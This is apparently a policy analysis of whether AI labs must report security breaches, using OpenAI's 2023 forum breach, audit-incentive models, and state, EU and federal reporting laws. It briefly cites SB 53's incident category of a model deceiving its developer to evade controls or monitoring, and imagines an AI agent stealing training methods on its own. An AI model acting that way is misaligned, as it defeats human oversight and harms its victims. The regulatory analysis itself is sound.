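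US securities guidance already called for these companies to disclose attacks that did material damage, but it left them to judge what was material. A clearer rule may work better. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade shares on news of an undisclosed attack when state law clearly required them to report it than when reporting was left more to their discretion. The study measured trading, so it is only indirect evidence about reporting.

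### Whom companies tell

Surveys can also pick up breaches that never became public. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Of those businesses, 40% had reported their most disruptive breach or attack to anyone outside the organisation. The survey covered 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*.

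Even the 40% includes businesses that told only their outside IT provider. Only 204 businesses in the sample had told anyone other than an outside IT provider or a parent company, and few of those told the police.

| Where these businesses reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Bank, building society or card company | 26% |
| Internet or network provider | 11% |
| Action Fraud, the national fraud reporting centre | 9% |
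| Police | 6% |
| Clients or customers | 5% |
| Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator | 2% |
| National Cyber Security Centre | under 0.5% |

Among businesses that did not report their breach to anyone, 72% said it was not significant enough to report. Another 10% did not know whom to tell, and 5% thought reporting would make no difference. Most of those who considered their breach insignificant were probably right, because 69% of businesses named phishing, usually a fraudulent email, as their most disruptive attack. Intrusions like the one at OpenAI were very rare in this survey. Fewer than 0.5% of all businesses, and 2% of large ones, said that someone had listened in on their video conferences or instant messages.

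OpenAI's response in 2023 fits the general pattern among businesses. In a survey, 81% of businesses said they inform, or would inform, their directors after an incident, while 49% said the same about informing a regulator when required. In the survey's longer interviews, the main reasons for reporting an incident seemed to be a breach of personal data or a large financial loss. As far as is known, the forum breach involved neither.

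### Whether notification laws work

American states wrote their breach notification laws to protect people whose personal data a company had lost. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that these laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

Romanosky and colleagues used identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, rather than counts of breaches before and after each law, because a law that makes companies report breaches will make breaches look more common. They had a figure for each state for every six months from 2002 to 2009, 800 observations in all. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare them while allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes over time.

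The laws could have worked in two ways. People who received a notice could block their cards or freeze their credit, and companies could improve their security to avoid having to send notices. The data do not show how much each contributed.

The effect was modest. Companies caused at most 35% of the identity thefts with a known cause, so a 6.1% fall in the thefts they caused is a fall of about 2% in the total. The figures depend on victims reporting thefts, and many do not. They also do not measure what share of breaches companies reported.

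*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled". In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari objects that legal scholars have treated all of the laws as doing the same thing. Some also require companies to tell regulators or credit agencies, and they differ in who can enforce them and how likely harm must be before a company has to act. Kesari notes that all fifty states had such a law by 2018, which leaves no states without one to compare with the rest.

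Little of this evidence applies directly to the theft of a training method, because customers who were notified would have nothing to act on. Labs that had to report thefts might still spend more to prevent them, but they would face less public pressure to do so if the reports were confidential.

### Why a duty to report may not produce reports

*The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models a law that requires companies to report breaches to a government authority. Two companies each decide how much to spend on security and whether to report a breach. An intruder who breaks into one company may then get into the other. The authority can use a report to help the other company protect itself, but reporting burdens the first company, for example by taking up staff time or by damaging its reputation if the authority publishes the news.

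In the model, a company has no selfish reason to report a breach because the benefit goes to the other company. Without audits, no company reports, however large the penalty for silence, because the authority can't punish a company for hiding a breach it never learns about.

Now suppose the authority audits a share *a* of the companies at random, and an audit always finds a breach. A company that reports pays the disclosure cost *q*. A company that hides its breach pays nothing if it escapes an audit. If it is audited, it pays the disclosure cost and a penalty *S*, so its expected cost is *a* × (*q* + *S*). It will therefore report if

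*a* ≥ *q* ÷ (*q* + *S*)

If the penalty equals the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme applied this to Germany, which had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees, and arrived at over 40,000 audits. A larger penalty reduces the number of audits needed.

| Penalty, as a multiple of the disclosure cost | Share of companies to audit |
| --- | --- |
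| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The auditors in the model cannot tell a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it, and Laube and Böhme assume in their examples that companies miss 20% of breaches. Although the last row looks cheap, its rare audits and huge penalties would leave a few of these companies facing ruinous fines for breaches they did not know about. By the formula, a company that missed a breach has the same expected cost, *q*, in every row of the table, but in the last row a single unlucky company pays what many would otherwise have shared.

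If the authority audits far more often than it needs to, companies may spend more on security than is best for society. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found, in a related model, that the duty to report breaches can also lead companies to spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though some ways of enforcing the law shift spending back towards prevention.

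Laube and Böhme conclude that such a law makes most sense when breaches spread easily between companies, reporting costs companies little, companies notice most breaches, and the authority makes good use of what it learns. They had no evidence on the last condition. GAO found that US agencies do not make full use of what victims tell them, which is a reason to doubt that this condition is met.

Even companies that intend to comply may report late. *Delay in Reporting Security Incidents in Critical Information Systems* (2026), a review of 14 academic sources, found that late reporting remains a systemic problem in Europe despite clear legal deadlines. One cause is the gap between what technical investigators produce and what the legal forms require. Simpler forms might narrow that gap, which penalties won't do much to fix.

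### How the model fits AI labs

Audits are far more practical for AI labs than for German companies, because there are so few leading labs. If a law covered ten of them, auditing half of them each year would mean five audits. Auditors could also tell concealment from ignorance better than they can in the model. At OpenAI, the April 2023 all-hands meeting would have been clear evidence that executives knew of the breach.

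A law could punish only companies that knew of a breach and hid it. This would be fairer, but it would weaken the incentive to look for breaches, because a lab that keeps poor records would know of few breaches. A separate duty to log access to systems that hold unpublished research would reduce this problem.

The assumption that an audit finds every breach is much too optimistic for thefts of ideas. An intruder who uses a stolen password to read a chat channel may look just like the employee who owns the account. If audits find only half of such intrusions, the authority has to audit twice as often for the same effect. When the penalty is no larger than the disclosure cost, the authority has to audit every lab every year.

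The idea that breaches spread between companies applies only partly to AI labs. Labs use some of the same outside software, so a warning about a flaw in it could protect several of them. But reading OpenAI's design notes does not give a thief access to Anthropic's network. The larger harm to other labs may be that a new competitor has caught up, which the authority cannot undo by passing on a warning.

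### Confidential reports to a government body

Most proposals for AI labs try to reduce the downsides of reporting for the lab. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of improving AI security. The respondents ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter theft or sabotage by foreign states, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Under this proposal, labs, other companies and governments would use dedicated, trusted systems to exchange incident reports, intelligence about attackers and lessons learned.

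The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group and does not measure what sharing achieves. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to AI labs and would benefit from some of the recommendations, particularly those on audits. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Auditing, which ranked seventh in importance, would more obviously benefit Irregular than incident sharing would.

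A confidential report spares the lab most of the publicity. In Laube and Böhme's formula, suppose the penalty is 1 and confidentiality reduces the disclosure cost from 1 to 0.25. The share of labs the authority has to audit then falls from 50% to 20%. If labs expect one report in three to leak, and a leaked report has the same disclosure cost as a public announcement, the expected disclosure cost rises to 0.5 and the share to 33%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how leaks would make other labs less willing to report, as well as embarrassing the labs concerned.

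The most serious objection to a government register of thefts is that it could leak. A file describing how intruders got into every leading lab would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Governments do lose sensitive files. In 2015, the United States disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. An agency can reduce the danger by asking only how and when the intruder got in and roughly what kind of material was exposed.

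A report can also become public through a public-records request. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts information shared under it from these requests. The law covers technical signs of an attack and can cover a description of what the intruder took. While Congress was still debating the bills behind it, Laube and Böhme described plans to also protect companies from liability if they shared information about breaches with the Department of Homeland Security.

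This law was in force in 2023, so OpenAI could probably have shared at least the technical details of the intrusion with some legal protection. Evidently, such protection doesn't make a company report a breach if it sees no reason to. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025 and then revived it through short extensions, one of which ran only until 30 September 2026. A lab that discovers a breach now has to check whether the protection still applies before relying on it.

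### Sharing among labs

Labs can also warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to advanced AI. This agreement is the closest thing the leading labs have to a private warning system, but it is voluntary, and a break-in at an ordinary messaging program may not count as specific to AI.

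In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US government proposed a broader body called the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security and modelled on the centres that other industries already use. It would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure, so it would serve many companies besides the labs. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study still treated a trusted system for sharing incidents as something that needed to be built.

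The model of Gordon and colleagues suggests that members of any such club will stop sharing unless they are rewarded for it. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified intelligence about attackers with the labs, which could serve as the reward. A government would tell a lab which foreign groups were targeting it only if the lab reported its break-ins. However, a government may be unwilling to withhold a warning from a lab under attack just because the lab had not reported an earlier breach.

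Labs may also fear that a rival will use a report against them, for example when competing for the same customer. If an independent body passed on the warnings without naming the breached lab, rivals might still guess which lab it was, but they could not prove it, so the guess would be less useful in a sales pitch.

### Near misses and the flood of reports

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when an intruder reaches a research server but leaves before copying anything. Near misses are useful because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm, and they should also be easier to admit. The best-known model for reporting them is in American aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976 and removes the names before sharing what it learns. Pilots have less reason to fear reporting to NASA because it does not regulate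 them.

Several AI reporting systems already accept near misses, though they mainly cover flaws in AI products. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 of them in *FLARE-AI*, including systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only 3 let the reporter stay anonymous, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The researchers then built their own system with advice from 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Frontier Model Forum. It accepts reports of flaws and hazards as well as incidents, and can send one report to several recipients at once.

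These systems mostly serve outsiders who find a fault in an AI product, and most would be of little use to a lab reporting its own security breach. One exception is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's incident form. It has 18 to 20 required fields, compared with 6 in FLARE-AI. In the consultations, people who file reports wanted short forms, while those who receive them wanted enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues therefore ask a few sorting questions first and show further questions only where they apply.

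A short form also makes people more likely to report trivial incidents. One large business told the UK survey that it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week. If ten labs each reported that many, the authority would receive over half a million reports a year, and a report of a stolen training method could easily go unread. Romanosky and colleagues cite a similar warning from the legal scholar Fred Cate that members of the public who receive too many breach notices may stop paying attention to them.

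A narrow reporting threshold would deal with most of this. It could require a lab to report only when an unauthorised person had entered a system that held model weights or unpublished research, whether or not the lab could prove that anything was taken. This would cover the OpenAI breach but not blocked phishing emails. Labs could share summaries of lesser incidents with each other, without a deadline.

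### Whether a report can be used against the lab

A lab's lawyers will worry that a regulator could treat a report as an admission of poor security, or that customers or investors could demand it in a lawsuit. Full immunity would remove that fear, but it would go too far, because a lab that had ignored years of warnings from its own staff could avoid all liability by reporting a theft.

A better rule would bar regulators and courts from using the report itself, but let them investigate the breach and use evidence they found on their own. The lab would lose this protection if it lied or reported late. Labs would still have some reason not to report, because a regulator who has read a report knows where to look. Sending the reports to an agency with no power to punish labs, as aviation does, would help, as long as the agency did not routinely pass them on.

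Confidentiality and legal protection make reporting less harmful to a lab, but the lab is still better off in the short run if it says nothing and nobody finds out. By Laube and Böhme's reasoning, it will stay silent unless reporting does it no harm or silence carries some risk. Regular audits could create that risk, and they would be affordable with only a handful of labs to check. It is much less certain that auditors could find traces of someone who had only read a staff forum.

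## Would the law have required a report in 2023, and would it today?

On the facts made public so far, it is very unlikely that any law required OpenAI to report the forum breach in the spring of 2023. If the same breach happened today, the American laws written specifically for AI labs would not require a report either. They cover stolen model weights only if someone is hurt, and they do not mention stolen methods. A lab with staff in Europe might have to report under data protection law, but only because the messages had employees' names on them.

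The intruder read messages on a staff forum and took design details, reportedly of GPT-4, but no model weights or customer data. Nobody was injured. OpenAI was a private company. Its executives believed the intruder was acting alone. OpenAI has not said how the intruder got in or what the messages contained about its employees, and both could affect the legal answer.

### The law in spring 2023

State breach notification laws cover only certain kinds of personal data. California's law, the most relevant one for a company based in San Francisco, applies when an unauthorised person acquires a resident's name together with sensitive information such as a Social Security number, passport number or medical information. It also applies to an email address together with its password. It doesn't cover a description of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

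California's notice requirement also covers employees who live in the state. If someone had sent a colleague's passport number or personal login through one of the exposed channels, OpenAI may have owed that colleague a notice. Announcing the breach at an all-hands meeting would not have been enough, because California requires a written notice containing specific information. No public evidence shows that the channels held such personal data, though only OpenAI could have checked.

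The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data much more broadly, as any information about an identifiable person. A message with its author's name on it qualifies, whatever its subject. A company that discovers unauthorised access to such data must tell a data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. But the GDPR covers a company with no European establishment only when it handles data to offer goods or services to people in the EU or to monitor their behaviour, and OpenAI announced its first European offices only later in 2023. The law therefore covered the data of ChatGPT's European users, but probably not messages between American engineers discussing model design.

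Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. Its duties do not begin until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes final rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026), and in spring 2023 the agency had not yet published a draft. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, had proposed an incident disclosure rule but did not adopt it until July 2023. The rule also applies to companies that report to the SEC, mainly those with publicly traded shares, and OpenAI was not one of them.

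American law does not generally require the victim of a crime to report it. Concealing a felony can be a federal offence, but courts have held that this takes an active step to hide the crime, not just silence.

OpenAI therefore probably broke no reporting law, unless the messages contained employees' sensitive details. Even if the intruder had done something much worse and copied GPT-4's weights, but accessed no personal data, none of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell anyone.

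### What counts as an incident under the state AI laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. It requires the developer of a "frontier model", one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text, as copied in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), recognises four kinds of incident:

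- Someone accesses, alters or copies a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

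The forum breach is none of these. The law defines model weights as only the learned numbers, so a discussion of the model's architecture does not count. Even if the intruder had taken the weights, OpenAI would not have had to report the theft unless it led to an injury.

The injury condition probably applies to accessing and modifying weights as well as copying them, because all three terms share the same object and the condition comes at the end of the sentence. Even if it applied only to copying, the result for the forum breach would be the same.

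The injury condition also weakens the law's emergency deadline. A developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But a theft of weights becomes a critical safety incident only after someone has been hurt. If a lab learns that a violent group has stolen its model and is preparing to use it, the text does not require a warning until the first injury.

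Even after an injury, a developer may not know that it has anything to report. A thief can run a stolen model on private computers for years, perhaps in another country. If the thief uses it to help make a weapon, investigators may never find out which model was involved. The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so they have not started if it knows of the theft but not of the injury.

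The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. That property could in theory include stolen secrets, because the law counts intangible property, which would normally include trade secrets. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count, so the secrets themselves would have to be worth more than $1 billion.

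But the model also has to do one of a few things the law lists, such as carrying out a cyberattack or a theft without meaningful human oversight. A person breaking into a forum would not meet this condition, but an AI agent that stole a billion dollars' worth of training methods on its own might. If it did, the agent's developer would have to report the theft, but the lab that was robbed would not, because the law covers incidents pertaining to a developer's own models.

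GPT-4 may not have been a frontier model under this law. According to the rumour that Aschenbrenner cited, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 312 trillion operations a second, so at full speed the cluster would need about 148 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Training usually gets only a third to a half of a chip's maximum speed, so it would actually take about 300 to 450 days, which is very long for a single training run. Newer models can exceed the threshold, so this obstacle would matter less for a similar breach at a leading lab today.

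### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied California's definition almost word for word. New York's amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's law takes effect the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In both states, as in California, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and a theft of methods does not count.

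The main difference for reporting is speed. New York gives developers 72 hours after they determine that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. They report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also gives developers 72 hours from when they reasonably believe such an incident has occurred, and requires them to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

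All three states exempt these reports from public-records requests. Officials will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, in 2028 in New York and by 2029 in Illinois. The public therefore might not hear about a breach even if it met the definition and was reported. The states may pass reports to other authorities, so federal investigators could learn of it.

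In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, so the first penalty would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example, a fine this small would have little effect on whether a lab reported a theft it expected to stay secret.

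Illinois law could also make a security failure public through audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their published safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with redactions. An auditor who found that weights had been stolen might have to describe the security failure even if nobody was hurt. The law doesn't require the framework to cover how the developer protects training methods, so an auditor would have less reason to look at a staff forum.

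### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. By the rough calculation above, GPT-4 probably exceeded the EU threshold.

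A serious incident is one in which an AI system's failure or involvement leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The theft of design notes from a messaging program doesn't fit this definition, because the messaging program was not the AI system and the model played no part in the theft.

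A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet their duties under the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, such as the copying of its weights. Unlike the American state laws, it covers stolen weights even if the theft injures no one.

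The code probably would not have required a report of the forum breach. Its example of copied weights suggests that something has to happen to or through the model itself, although a lawyer could argue that stealing GPT-4's design "involved" GPT-4. If the code had required a report, the AI Office would have had to keep the information confidential.

### The infrastructure law

Once CIRCIA takes effect, it may cover a theft of secrets that the AI laws miss, although it does not mention AI. It would generally require companies to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred. CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The review was still under way on 11 November, and the duty to report was not yet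 in force. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

A company would have to report an incident only if it belonged to a covered group and the incident was substantial.

The draft rule would cover, among others, any company that operates in one of 16 sectors, including information technology, and is too big to count as a small business. Infosecurity Magazine quotes a security executive's estimate that about 316,000 organisations would be covered. A leading AI lab seems to be one of them. But as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out, the draft relies on official sector descriptions, many of which date from 2015. Those descriptions are older than ChatGPT, and officials did not write them to decide whom a regulation covers. The agency could still narrow the group in the final rule.

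The forum breach clearly harmed the confidentiality of information on a company system, but it is harder to say whether the loss was substantial. OpenAI could say that the intruder saw only channels open to the whole staff and that its services kept running. An official could reply that the channels contained unpublished details of the company's most important product. Under the draft, the answer depends on the facts of each case, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about this one to settle it.

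Whether a report is required might depend more on how the intruder got in than on how valuable the secrets were. A separate part of the draft covers break-ins through a compromised supplier, such as a company that hosts data. The case for a report would therefore be much stronger if the intruder had reached OpenAI's messages by first breaking into the messaging provider than if they had guessed or stolen an employee's password.

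CIRCIA also addresses some of the fears that make companies reluctant to report. It keeps reports out of public-records requests and lawsuits, and it bars regulators from punishing a company based on information they obtained only from its report. If a company fails to report, CISA can issue a subpoena and then go to court.

CISA held public meetings on the draft in June 2026. In *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) took them as a hint of how the final rule might handle important disputes. Many companies have asked for fewer burdens and clearer definitions. The final rule could define "substantial" quite differently from the draft.

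### Listed companies, defence work and European staff

Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to publicly disclose a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. They must make that decision without unreasonable delay. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Companies may leave out technical details that would hinder their response, and the US Attorney General can delay the disclosure for reasons of national security or public safety.

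A private company has no duty under this rule. A listed company makes the first judgement about whether an incident is material. The theft of its latest model's design could well be material to a listed lab, since much of the lab's value depends on its lead over competitors. The same theft might be immaterial to Alphabet, the listed company that owns Google DeepMind, because Alphabet earns so much from advertising.

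Some defence contractors must also report cyber incidents to the Department of War within 72 hours under their government contracts, according to Mondaq. A lab with such a contract would normally have to report a breach only if the intruder reached a system that held defence information or supported the defence work. A general staff forum should hold no such information, though a careless employee could post it there.

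The GDPR now covers more of what happens inside American labs, because several of them have offices in the EU. If an intruder read messages by or about staff in Dublin, the lab would have to decide within 72 hours whether the breach was likely to put those people's rights at risk. Complaints about a manager or messages about someone's illness might do so, while technical discussion with names attached might not. Even if the lab decided the risk was too low to report, it would have to keep a record of the breach, which a regulator could later ask to see.

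The table applies the law at the end of 2026 to a breach like OpenAI's at a private lab.

| Law | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Is the report public? | Result for these facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State breach laws (California's, for example) | Certain sensitive personal data taken | The people affected, and the Attorney General if more than 500 Californians are affected | 30 days for the people affected | The state publishes a sample notice for large breaches | No report, unless messages held such data about staff |
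| GDPR | Personal data breach likely to create a risk | Data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours for the authority | Usually not | Possible, if the lab has staff in the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No | No report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California's | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No | No report |
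| Illinois's law, from January 2027 | Same as California's | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours | No | No report |
| EU AI Act and its code | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach that involves the model | AI Office | 5 days for such a breach under the code | No | Probably no report |
| CIRCIA, once in force | Substantial cyber incident | CISA | 72 hours | No | Uncertain |
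| SEC rule | Material cyber incident at a listed company | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after the company finds it material | Yes | No report |

### If one fact had been different

Each column of the next table changes one fact and keeps the others the same. The table assumes that the three state AI laws and CIRCIA are in force, and that CIRCIA's final rule resembles the draft.

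| Law | Weights also taken | Customer data also taken | Company listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State breach laws | No change | Report if the data are of a listed kind | No change |
| GDPR | No change | Report likely if the customers are in the EU | No change |
| The three state AI laws | Still no report without an injury | No change | No change |
| EU AI Act and its code | Report likely from a signatory | Probably no change | No change |
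| CIRCIA | Report likely | Report more likely | No change |
| SEC rule | No change | No change | Public announcement if material |

Even if an unknown intruder stole a complete copy of its best model's weights, a lab would have no general duty to tell an American authority until CIRCIA takes effect. In Europe, a lab that signed the code would have five days to report the same theft. An American lab could therefore have to tell EU officials about a theft that it could lawfully keep from federal and California officials.

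A duty to report is much more likely if an intruder takes customer data. Under California's law, though, names and chat histories might not trigger that duty unless they included something like medical information or passwords. The GDPR covers all personal data, which would clearly include people's private conversations. Both laws already existed in 2023, so OpenAI would probably have had to notify someone then if the intruder had taken its users' conversations.

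Of the three changes, only a stock market listing could force a company to announce the theft of ideas alone. Because the rule is meant to inform investors, it would apply only if the theft mattered to the company's value. A theft that helped a hostile state but did little commercial damage might not have to be announced.

The executives' belief that the intruder was acting alone makes little difference under any of these laws, because none of them defines an incident by whether the intruder worked for a foreign government. A government connection might affect how an investor judged the damage or how seriously CISA took the case, but if OpenAI had a clear duty to report, concluding that the intruder was a private individual would not have removed it.

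### Why legislators chose narrow triggers

SB 53's drafters were mainly thinking about harm done by AI models. The law's opening findings describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI systems, meaning their effects after release. A California State Senate press release cited reportable incidents such as weapons threats that a model makes possible, major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. From this point of view, the theft of a model from a lab matters only if the model later hurts someone.

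There were also political reasons for a narrow law. California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. That bill would have required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident", including the theft of model weights if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as narrower than SB 1047 and its approach as "light-touch".

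New York followed a similar path. Its original RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also covered thefts of model weights that injured no one, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. By then she had already agreed with legislators to rewrite the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so the broader definition never took effect. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the change brought the law closer to California's and may make it easier for developers to comply in several states.

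New York kept its 72-hour deadline but gave up the broader definition of a reportable event. That was a poor trade where secrets are stolen, because a short deadline is useful only if the theft has to be reported.

Supporters of SB 53 can fairly say that it created a reporting system where none had existed. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* argued that governments need to hear about critical incidents, such as harm from stolen weights, so they can intervene before the incidents become catastrophes. This is a good argument for reporting, but also against the injury condition, since officials would have more time to intervene if they learned of the theft before anyone was hurt.

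Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against using the law as a national model, partly because SB 53 cannot easily be updated. California has an active legislature that can amend its own laws, but a federal standard might stay unchanged for much longer. The group wants federal agencies to have the power to set standards and enforce them.

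The text of SB 53 supports this complaint. Each year, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions that determine which companies the law covers ("frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer"). It has no similar duty to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which determines whether those companies must report a theft.

Other critics want reports to cover different kinds of harm. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* criticizes Illinois's reporting duty for leaving out harms such as discrimination in layoffs. Adding every harm that critics have proposed could make the most serious reports harder to notice, which is a good reason to keep the definition fairly short.

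That is a weak reason to exclude stolen weights, however. Successful thefts of a leading model's weights should be rare, and the law already defines what a weight is, so requiring a report of each theft would add little work for the labs or the agencies. Legislators were also willing to require a report before anyone was hurt, since the fourth kind of incident in SB 53 is a model deceiving its lab in a dangerous way. The law doesn't require such an early report when a hostile state steals a model.

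A reporting rule for algorithmic secrets is harder to write. Every researcher who changes jobs remembers some of them, and a lab and an official could easily disagree about whether a few messages revealed anything valuable. Legislators had good reason not to make labs report every leaked idea, but they could have used the threshold suggested earlier, unauthorised entry to a system that holds unpublished research, which would avoid disputes about the value of what leaked.

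New York could try to require confidential reports of stolen model weights or break-ins to research systems without passing a new law. The RAISE Act lets the state's AI office consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. A lab might challenge such a rule in court by arguing that legislators deliberately left these cases out when they defined a critical safety incident.

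## How have AI labs disclosed security incidents since?

AI labs have told officials about several thefts and break-ins since 2023, but the public has usually learned of them first from others, such as prosecutors, victims or newspapers. Useful points of comparison are what the intruder took or harmed, who discovered the incident, who told the public first, how long the lab had known by then, and whether the lab told the authorities.

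### Customer data stolen from a supplier

In November 2025 OpenAI announced that an attacker had stolen customer data from Mixpanel, a company that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel learned of the theft on 9 November, told OpenAI it was investigating, and shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day and was already contacting the people affected. It did not say when Mixpanel had first warned it, so it may have known about the problem for up to 17 days before announcing it.

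The attacker may have obtained names, email addresses, rough locations, browser details and account identifiers, but no chats, passwords or payment details. OpenAI warned customers that someone could use this information to write convincing fraudulent emails. Customers could act on this warning, which would not have been true of a notice about the 2023 forum breach.

OpenAI also had little chance of keeping this theft secret, because Mixpanel already knew about it and European data protection law probably required a report. The announcement was less embarrassing than most because OpenAI could say that the attacker had never entered its own systems. OpenAI has since stopped using Mixpanel.

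The notice at first described the people affected as users of the API, the service through which developers build on OpenAI's models. On 19 December OpenAI added that some ChatGPT users were also affected. It said it had notified them at the same time as the other affected users, so the omission misled the public but not the people whose data the attacker took.

### Break-ins by researchers

Hacktron researchers got into OpenAI's systems in July 2026 while working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find and report flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* dates their entry to 25 July. They reached some employees' ChatGPT accounts and OpenAI's private code, and proposed a harmless change to the code to prove they had access. They said they then stopped, without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14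 hours of their report and paid them $6,500.

The public learned of the break-in on 18 September, 55 days after it happened, when Hacktron posted an account on X. Some delay is normal, because an early announcement could help other attackers use the same flaw. OpenAI repaired its own systems within a day, but another software maker also had to fix its product. That second fix could explain some or all of the delay, depending on when the company finished it.

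OpenAI had less to investigate here than in 2023, because it knew who the intruders were and they had told it what they did. Its spokesperson told Reuters, in the report on NDTV, that the company later thanked them. Still, the researchers had reached source code, which OpenAI says the 2023 hacker did not, and they announced the intrusion rather than OpenAI.

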